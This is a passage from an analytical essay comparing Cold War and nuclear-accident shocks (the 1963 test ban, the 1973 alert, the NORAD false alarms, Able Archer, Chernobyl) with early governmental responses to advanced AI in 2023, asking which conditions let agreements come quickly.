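The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and the Americans never carried out the tests they had been planning there for 1964.

France and China kept testing in the air. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and had carried out 23 atmospheric tests by 1980. Those 73 tests took place over about sixteen years, whereas the four nuclear powers of the time carried out a record 178 tests of all kinds in 1962 alone.

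Fallout therefore dropped sharply, which Kimball and Boese consider the treaty's main purpose. The benefit to health was probably large. A study by two American health agencies, completed in 2001, tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Underground testing increased after 1963, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. The busiest periods before the treaty were 1953 to 1958, with 231 atmospheric tests, and 1961 to 1962, with more than 200 tests of all kinds. Even allowing for earlier tests in other years, probably more than two-thirds of the total came after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

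Those tests were useful to the military. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without them the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets.

The treaty also did little to stop new countries from getting the bomb. China ignored it, and India, which had joined, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974 without breaking it. The number of nuclear-armed states has roughly doubled since 1963 but remains far below the fifteen to twenty-five that Kennedy feared. Other treaties, alliances and the cost of a weapons programme probably did more than the test ban to limit that number.

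### Did the treaty delay a comprehensive ban?

Kimball and Boese argue that by ending the most visible tests, the treaty weakened public pressure for a comprehensive ban. The dates are consistent with this. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and in the meantime the superpowers agreed only on modest limits. A 1974 treaty capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990.

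In Harris's poll, only 10 percent of respondents gave less fallout as their reason for supporting a ban without conditions. More of them wanted to end testing altogether or reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the treaty did not end testing. So if the pressure faded, it was probably not because most supporters had got what they wanted. They may have stopped noticing tests once they were underground. The safeguards also gave the laboratories and the armed forces a larger underground programme to defend, which may have mattered as much as public opinion.

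In any case, the dispute over inspections meant that Kennedy did not have a comprehensive treaty to choose instead.

The test ban also influenced the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The later treaty's preamble recalls the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests, and its withdrawal clause repeats the phrase "extraordinary events". Some also credit the test ban with opening the way to the later treaty, but this is harder to show, because Harriman had found no interest in the subject in Moscow and the negotiations took another five years. Kimball and Boese claim only that the test ban set a precedent, which seems about right.

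### The comprehensive treaty in 2026

Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests in 1992, after the Cold War, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. The conference there could act only by consensus, which it failed to reach (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

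The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can come into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it. In 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. President Bill Clinton had offered six safeguards based on those of 1963, and the Joint Chiefs again supported ratification on that condition. Jesse Helms, a leader of the opposition, said he had no problem with the safeguards but still opposed the treaty. In 1963 the government could make up for the lost tests by doing more underground. A comprehensive ban ruled out underground tests too, so similar safeguards gave doubtful senators less reason to support it.

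By October 2026, 188 countries had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A 179th country had recently ratified it, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports. But nine of the 44 ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2017.

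In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions. The United States has since accused China of conducting a very small test at its former test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia and China deny testing, and the international monitoring data on the 2020 event are inconclusive.

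As of September 2026, the administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive testing, though the Arms Control Association believed it was still exploring the option. The 1963 treaty would require any such test to take place underground. On 30 September American scientists set off conventional explosives below ground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads. A week later *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing to let each side visit the other's nuclear sites. The comprehensive test ban treaty provides for short-notice inspections once it comes into force, but neither country has ratified it.

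## Why did other nuclear scares bring no quick agreement?

Between 1973 and 1983 the superpowers went through several other nuclear scares, and in the year after each one they reached almost no agreements that addressed it. Historians of arms control return to the Cuban missile crisis and the Moscow coup because agreements followed them, but studying only those two cases would make shocks seem more likely to produce agreement than they are.

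### The alert of October 1973

In June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which took effect the same day. It required the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear conflict appeared (United Nations, 1974).

Less than four months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. As the war was ending, Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was violating a ceasefire and had trapped Egypt's Third Army. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the American documents, finds that Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had all but given Israel permission for the violations.

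On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might send in troops on its own if the Americans would not join it. Nixon was reportedly indisposed, so Kissinger convened senior officials, who raised the alert level to DEFCON 3, Russia Matters reports. This was one step below the level American forces had reached during the missile crisis. The officials raised the alert before answering Brezhnev, despite the June agreement.

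The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met in the Kremlin later that morning. A foreign ministry official who attended recalled in the Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* that Brezhnev was indignant and could not see what the alert had to do with his letter. The same day, the UN Security Council passed a new ceasefire resolution, which the Nixon Foundation (2014) credits with ending the war.

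The alert was in the news within hours, and NATO governments complained that Washington had not warned them. Over the next year Kissinger put most of his effort into separating the armies in the Middle East. In July 1974 the superpowers signed the treaty capping underground tests, but it did not cover alerts or wars between their allies. Kissinger believed the war had left the United States in a "central position" in the region and the Soviet Union "defeated", so he had little reason to offer Moscow anything. The two governments also already had an agreement for this kind of crisis, though it had not stopped either of them from threatening to act alone.

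### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way. Software for testing the computers had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber force. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

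Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) has attached to it a reassuring account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter. Brown wrote that officers noticed within about a minute that satellites and radars detected nothing, and ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. Documents published in 2020 are hard to reconcile with this account. The National Security Archive highlights one in which NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

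The best-known story about this alarm may come from a later false alarm, on 3 June 1980. William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, reportedly woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say it was a mistake. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, heard this from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates it to 9 November. But it was after the June alarm that Odom wrote of monitoring a warning call the previous night and finding it "eerie".

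American newspapers reported the November scare within two days. On 13 November Vance, Carter's secretary of state, passed on a protest from Brezhnev (Vance 1979). Brezhnev complained that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without the president's knowledge, and said such matters should be free of errors, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was right that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time.

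Odom did not believe Brezhnev was worried. NATO was to decide in December whether to accept new American missiles in Western Europe, and in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* Odom called the protest "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) contains a briefing for the allies based on the same suspicion. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. He thought false alerts were fairly common and that his colleagues were complacent about them. He lost the argument, and on 4 December a mid-level official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviet government answered that its concern had been "profound and natural". Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and in January Carter asked the Senate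 to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Brezhnev had signed in June.

Brown had told Carter that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning. But on 3 June 1980 a different fault made a NORAD computer replace some of the zeros in its routine messages with twos, so they showed 2 and then 200 missiles launched instead of "000". Bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although engineers could not make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this explanation in Brown's report.

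Soviet diplomats also brought up the June alarms, and Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told them that human judgement prevented any danger of war. The remedies were changes the United States made to its own warning system. NORAD got a separate computer for tests, which it had asked for before November 1979 but had not received for lack of money. Engineers added an alarm that sounded when a warning message arrived, so that someone would check it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that by blaming a chip or a tape, officials avoided asking whether the whole system was badly designed.

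Rules already existed in this case too. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1976 the governments added a protocol on emergency messages, which seems to have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Yet Brezhnev wrote in 1979 as if he had learned of the false alarm from published reports.

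### September and November 1983

By 1983 relations were worse. In June Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, spoke with Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the 1963 test ban. According to Harriman's notes, published by the National Security Archive (2013), Andropov warned that the superpowers were nearing a "dangerous 'red line'" and could go to war through miscalculation. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

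On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided at once that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. The American government did not know about the incident, so it could not respond to it. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described the incident in a Russian military journal in 1993.

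Six weeks after the false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for ordering nuclear strikes. In the script, Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO then fired nuclear weapons at Eastern European cities and, when that did not stop the advance, launched an all-out attack. This part of the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. British intelligence dated the start of the whole exercise to 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes that date, based on an American Air Force report.

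During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed and advised against raising the alert level in response. The public first learned of this in 1988, when a book about Soviet defectors told the story of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain. Gordievsky said Moscow had feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

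### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* makes the fullest case that Soviet leaders were not alarmed by the Able Archer exercise. He used archives in Germany, the Czech Republic and Russia, and found that most Western accounts go back to Gordievsky. Nobody has found the telegram of 8 or 9 November in which, according to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters reported an American alert. RYaN, the intelligence project that was supposed to have warned Moscow of an attack, was still in development. An East German military report written before the exercise outlined its scenario and described the nuclear strikes as training. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page on Able Archer.

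The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but none about Able Archer. When it met on 15 November, it discussed domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO was moving to the nuclear part of the exercise, which suggests that the Soviets did not expect a real strike. Several senior Soviet officers and officials later denied that anyone had thought an attack was imminent.

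There is evidence on the other side, most of it from American intelligence. Perroots wrote a memorandum as he retired in January 1989, which the State Department published in February 2021. He reported that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if he had put American forces on alert too. His memorandum led to an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, which interviewed more than 75 people. In its 1990 report, which the National Security Archive (2015) got released, the board concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". It also thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. In an estimate of May 1984, American intelligence had concluded the opposite, that Soviet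 leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

The exercise was also less routine than Miles suggests. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four new features that year. For example, NATO changed the format of its messages and pretended to move its forces up through each stage of alert instead of starting at the top. In February 1984 a confidential Soviet General Staff journal complained that it had been hard to tell NATO's 1983 exercises from preparation for "large-scale aggression". Andropov had told the KGB in 1981 that its main task was to avoid missing signs of a coming nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). The later denials are also weaker evidence where the question was about "Able Archer", because, according to the National Security Archive, Soviet analysts knew the exercise as Autumn Forge 83, the name of the larger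 series it belonged to.

Petty disputes over the documents have not helped settle whether the 1983 war scare was real. In 2025 the State Department removed fifteen pages, including the Perroots memorandum, from its official online history without announcing it. The National Security Archive (2025), which had sued unsuccessfully for the original, republished them. The Archive has campaigned for years for the view that the scare was real, while Miles has argued that it was not. Miles restated his case for a wider readership in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), a month after the memorandum first appeared.

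The two sides are partly answering different questions. Miles argues convincingly that the men who could have ordered a Soviet first strike did not expect a Western one. His argument does not settle what could have gone wrong lower down, where Soviet squadrons were preparing nuclear weapons and American commanders were deciding whether to do the same. Perroots was writing about his own good judgement, but two senior CIA officials, whose agency had tended to play the scare down, agreed that it had been "a worrisome episode".

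Miles also cites the September alarm, arguing that if Soviet officers had really expected an attack, they would have challenged Petrov instead of believing him. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, thinks the alarm may be a better test of how the superpowers would behave in a crisis than an exercise they had seen many times. But officers may have dismissed the warning because they distrusted a satellite system that was barely a year old, in which case their calm is weaker evidence of how they saw the Americans.

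### Did 1983 have a delayed effect?

Almost no arms control followed in the twelve months after the scare. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November 1983, as the new American missiles arrived in Europe, and formal nuclear arms talks did not resume until March 1985. The only notable agreement, in July 1984, added fax to the hotline, an upgrade Reagan had proposed months before the scare.

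Reagan's attitude did change. On 18 November 1983, a week after the Able Archer exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. He and his secretary of state were setting up a small group to open new channels to Moscow, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech on US-Soviet relations. According to the National Security Archive, in March he wanted to ask his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders were really afraid or just "huffing and puffing", and he came to think that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat".

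It is hard to say how much of this came from Able Archer, which the diary entry does not mention. In October Reagan had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed". Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled that he told Reagan about Gordievsky's reports, but that Reagan concluded Soviet fears were either paranoid or faked and best ignored. The diary is the better evidence, since Reagan wrote it at the time and McFarlane was speaking in 1988. Torigian points out that the scare could have influenced Reagan even if it was imaginary, since what he believed about Soviet fear was what mattered for American policy.

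The agreements that people sometimes connect with 1983 came much later.

| Agreement | Date | Connection with the scare |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | September 1987 | Offices in each capital for exchanging routine notices, such as missile launches; not meant for managing crises |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 | Eliminated the Pershing II, which Soviet commanders feared; Reagan had proposed this in 1981 |
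| Notice of long-range missile launches | May 1988 | Filled gaps left by agreements of 1971 and 1972 |
| Notice of major strategic exercises | In force January 1990 | Deals with the kind of misunderstanding people feared in 1983 |

The last of these has the clearest link. In March 1984 some American officials already thought it wise to tell Moscow about future nuclear exercises. The eventual agreement required each side to give at least fourteen days' notice of one exercise a year involving heavy bombers (Nonproarchive, *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990). It took six years and would probably not have covered Able Archer, which was mainly a headquarters exercise.

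The missile treaty depended more on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and was willing to give up far more Soviet missiles than the Americans had in Europe. Reagan's change of mind made him more willing to deal with Gorbachev, but it would have achieved little with Andropov, who was dying, or with his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, who died within thirteen months of taking office.

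### Why nothing happened quickly

Secrecy fully explains why the September 1983 false alarm brought no quick agreement, and partly explains why Able Archer brought none. Governments cannot propose a treaty, and voters cannot demand one, in response to a false alarm they have not heard of. But newspapers reported the 1973 alert and the NORAD alarms within days, and those brought no quick agreement either.

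A lack of drafts explains little of why these scares brought no quick agreement. In 1973 and 1979 the governments had already signed agreements to consult or notify each other, but they made poor use of them. In 1983 Reagan's proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles was already two years old, but Moscow did not want it. The one real gap was a rule about military exercises, which nobody seems to have drafted in time.

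A leader's poor condition was an obstacle in two of the cases. Nixon was absent from the decision to go to DEFCON 3, and Andropov was governing from his sickbed during Able Archer. Mistrust was a bigger obstacle, because it made each side doubt that the other was frightened at all. Odom dismissed Brezhnev's protest as propaganda, and the CIA said much the same about Soviet fears in 1984. Kennedy and Khrushchev had little reason to trust each other after Cuba, but neither doubted that the other had been afraid of war.

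The best explanation for the lack of an agreement after the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 is that the United States could fix the faults itself. It could buy a test computer and rewrite its procedures without Soviet consent, and once it had, most officials considered the matter closed. A Soviet protest could embarrass the Americans but do little else. The Soviet Union could likewise fix the satellites behind its own false alarm in 1983, whereas neither government could have removed the missiles from Cuba so quietly.

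In all these episodes, the two governments saw different dangers, or only one of them saw any. In 1973 Washington thought it had deterred a Soviet intervention, while the Politburo thought the Americans had overreacted to a letter. In 1979 a mistake alarmed Brezhnev but, on the whole, reassured Brown. In 1983 the Americans did not know about Petrov and mostly did not believe in the Soviet war scare. A government that does not think it has been in danger will not concede much to avoid a repetition. Even when both sides recognise a danger, they may not reach agreement quickly, as the Berlin crisis of 1961 showed.

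## Which conditions did the quick agreements share?

Fear of war was not enough to produce an agreement, since the Berlin crisis of 1961 did not lead to a test ban. Something else separated 1963 and 1991 from the crises that produced no agreement. Political scientists have similarly asked why only a few disasters lead to new domestic laws.

### Kingdon and Birkland

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known answer in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the three "streams" in his account, which run mostly independently of one another. Problems compete for officials' attention. Experts and officials develop proposals, whether or not anyone is asking for them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what leaders can do. Occasionally all three streams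 come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. A "policy entrepreneur", someone who has been promoting a proposal, can then present it as the answer to the problem.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so a solution may have to exist beforehand. Most opportunities for agreement pass unused. The limited test ban fits this account well, since a draft already existed when Khrushchev changed his mind.

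Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", but he used it loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, limited it to sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal possible future harm to it. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, gives examples of both outcomes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get just as much attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem.

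Birkland's definition excludes the two scares of 1983, which stayed secret for years, but not the 1973 alert or the 1979 NORAD alarm, which became public faster than the missiles in Cuba did.

Both theories have limits when applied to arms control. Kingdon explained how an issue gets onto one government's agenda, but an agreement between rivals needs a window in both capitals at once. In the autumn of 1961 each side offered an atmospheric test ban when the other was not ready for one. *The multiple streams approach in foreign policy* has since used Kingdon's approach to explain diplomatic breakthroughs such as the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie, 2020) summarises another approach, Robert Putnam's "two-level game", in which governments bargain abroad while trying to satisfy the groups that put pressure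 on them at home. Averell Harriman was doing both when he told Andrei Gromyko that the Senate might reject a treaty without a withdrawal clause.

Kingdon's terms are also vague. A review of more than 300 articles found that researchers using them "do not all share the same definition of concepts". A historian who knows that a treaty was signed can always find that the streams had met. Narrower conditions are more useful because they are easier to prove wrong.

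### Eight attempts compared

The table compares three quick agreements with five attempts or crises that produced nothing comparable. It includes the comprehensive test ban talks of January 1963 because they followed the same shock as two of the successes. "Separate interest" means both governments had reasons to want the deal apart from the shock. A dash means no deal came close enough to judge.

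| Case | Text or plan ready | Few parties | Leaders in charge | No intrusive checking | Manageable approval | Separate interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick agreements** | | | | | | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a price | Yes |
| Hotline, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Needed but skipped | Yes | Yes |
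| **Failures** | | | | | | |
| Atmospheric test ban, September 1961 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Western side only |
| Comprehensive test ban, January 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Alert of October 1973 | Older agreement in force | Yes | One side only | – | – | No |
| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | Older agreement in force | Yes | One side only | – | – | No |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Partly | Yes | One side only | – | – | No |

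Every success had few parties, a manageable path to approval and a separate interest, with only minor qualifications. The number of parties doesn't explain why these efforts succeeded, because every failure also had few parties. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find from a wider set of historical cases that arms control is more feasible when it needs fewer states, but they studied whether limits last, not how quickly governments agree on them.

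A separate interest best distinguishes the successes from the failures. At least one side lacked it in four of the five failures. Before the missile crisis, both governments had included better communications in their disarmament plans, and before the Moscow coup, American officers had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. By contrast, when Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests in 1961, the Soviet Union had just started a series of them.

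Using the signing of a deal as evidence that governments wanted one risks circular reasoning. The evidence that they wanted one is strongest for the hotline, because of the earlier written plans. Khrushchev's interest in a limited test ban is less certain.

The comprehensive ban failed even though both sides wanted one. Much the same people and the same three governments were behind both it and the treaty signed that summer. The two differed mainly in the inspections they required and their prospects in the Senate. These problems were hard to separate, because the Senate was unlikely to accept as few inspections as Khrushchev offered. The treaty signed that summer avoided both by leaving out underground tests.

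The effect of leaders' involvement is also hard to isolate. Leaders spend time on agreements they already want, so their involvement may be partly a result of the separate interest. Still, Kennedy and Bush each overrode officials who would have slowed or weakened the deal. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that helps explain why this mattered. In their theory, policy can stand still for years under a "policy monopoly", which controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Kennedy loosened something like a monopoly when he kept the Joint Chiefs out of the Moscow talks. The hotline was mostly the work of diplomats and engineers and needed much less involvement from leaders.

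A ready text helped but was not enough, as the comprehensive ban shows. How complete the text had to be depended on the kind of agreement. Harriman needed treaty language that three governments could sign, while Bush needed only a list of weapons his own armed forces could give up.

Eight cases are too few to show much more than this. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, most of which never occurred. All three successes also involved the same two rivals. A different kind of shock that involved more countries gives a better idea of which conditions matter outside the Cold War.

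### Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government took two days to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe. Exactly five months after the explosion, the agency's members adopted two conventions. One requires states to give early warning of accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other sets rules for emergency assistance.

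The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) describes how the two conventions were drafted. The agency's board decided on 21 May to call a meeting of government experts. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July, split into working groups and finished both texts on 15 August, after 26 days. A special session of the full membership adopted them on 26 September. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the early warning convention needed acceptance by only three states and came into force on 27 October.

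Much of the preparation had already been done. The agency had circulated model assistance agreements in 1967 and published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. So the experts in 1986 were turning voluntary guidance into binding duties, much as Harriman and Gromyko had worked from a year-old draft.

The guidelines came partly from an earlier accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later asked the IAEA to start work on a convention, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Governments saw the benefits but expected the negotiations to take time, so they settled for guidelines first and might never have gone further without Chernobyl.

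The Option Space, a blog on AI governance that compares several disasters, attributes the lack of a treaty after Three Mile Island to the lack of harm abroad. The accident released very little radiation, and the United States could correct the faults by training operators and tightening its own rules. It responded to the NORAD alarms in much the same way, with repairs at home. Chernobyl harmed other countries, and the Soviet Union had not warned them. No neighbour acting alone could have prevented the accident or could ensure that it would be warned of another.

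This is probably the best evidence that a shock can speed up an agreement. The agency and the subject were the same in 1979 and 1986, and somebody proposed a convention both times. But the comparison is imperfect, because the guidelines existed only in 1986.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* adds that governments strengthened the system for reviewing one another's safety measures. The main reason for the difference is probably that the easy treaties already existed. Governments had agreed on early warning and assistance in 1986, and in 1994 they added a convention on the safety of nuclear plants. The obvious next step would have been compulsory international standards with inspections, which many governments had opposed since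 Chernobyl.

The Chernobyl conventions were agreed quickly even though 62 countries took part. An existing agency, the IAEA, seems to have made up for the large number of parties, since it already had both superpowers as members, a legal staff and an agreed way of adopting texts. According to The Option Space, the conventions would otherwise have taken years. That is plausible, but the agency was slower with its convention on protecting nuclear material from theft, which no disaster had pushed along. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, staff began studying the idea in 1974, the United States supplied a draft in 1977, and governments could not sign until March 1980. The convention then took almost seven years to collect the 21 ratifications it needed.

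The World Health Organization's experience is another reason not to rely on agencies. Its members decided in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They took more than three years to agree on one, and the United States stayed out. Governments disagreed about sharing samples of dangerous viruses and about where the pandemic had started, whereas after Chernobyl nobody doubted where the radiation had come from.

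### Are quick agreements quick because they ask little?

The Chernobyl conventions support this objection. The GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, notes that neither convention deals with preventing accidents. The United States and many other countries rejected compulsory safety standards and inspections as costly, impractical and an infringement of sovereignty. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets each state decide whether it can provide the help another requests.

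Even the duty to warn has gaps. It covers only accidents whose radiation crosses or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The Italian expert objected that this let the country where the accident happened decide whether it met these conditions. According to the GAO, some governments feared that the rule would allow the same kind of delay as in 1986.

A dispute over military accidents nearly prevented an agreement. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of activities connected with nuclear weapons. The experts then added an article saying that states "may notify" one another of other nuclear accidents. The governments with nuclear weapons said they would do so voluntarily, which Sweden accepted very reluctantly. Like the test ban negotiators, the experts saved the agreement by leaving out what the most powerful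 states would not accept.

Modest terms make a quick agreement possible, but governments also need a reason to hurry, and without one even a modest agreement can take years. The convention on nuclear theft dealt mainly with material in international transport, and it still took about six years to be signed. After Able Archer, the superpowers took six years to agree to announce one bomber exercise a year.

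The 1991 withdrawals are the strongest counterexample because the change was so large. They took thousands of warheads and whole types of weapon out of service.

The weapons withdrawn in 1991 were worth less to their owners than one might expect from how many there were. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. Many of these weapons had lost their main purpose with the end of the Warsaw Pact, so the extensive disarmament Bush asked for did not require much sacrifice.

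The withdrawals still mattered. Without the coup, the Pentagon officials who wanted to keep the artillery shells might have delayed the decision for years. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban by agreeing to a larger underground testing programme.

The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. In these cases, governments quickly gave up large numbers of weapons they could do without and tests they could largely replace, but they did not quickly give up any weapon they considered essential or let in foreign inspectors. Bush recognised the difference in 1991, when he left land-based missiles with several warheads to a formal treaty.

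## What have governments agreed after AI shocks so far?

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments had begun holding summits about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither the summits nor this agreement has limited how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### ChatGPT and the texts of 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within two months. The release only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials learned of it at about the same time as everyone else, but it did no obvious damage. Governments could measure the fallout after Chernobyl, but the danger from AI lay mostly in systems that might come later, and experts disagreed about how serious it was.

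The first proposals came from outside government. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if companies would not stop. No leading company announced a pause and no government ordered one. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which proposed no specific policy.

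Governments followed with texts of their own.

| Text | Date | Who signed or endorsed it | What it asked or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, eventually | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Statement on AI risk | 30 May 2023 | Several hundred researchers and executives at first | That governments and others treat extinction from AI as a global priority |
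| Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies | That companies test their models, manage the risks and report on them, all voluntarily |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | That governments work together to identify risks, and meet again |
| Bletchley statement on testing | 2 November 2023 | A smaller group of governments, without China, and leading AI companies | That governments help to test new models for dangerous abilities |

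The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit the next month. Both were at least partly responses to ChatGPT, since they focused on the kind of general-purpose model it had made famous.

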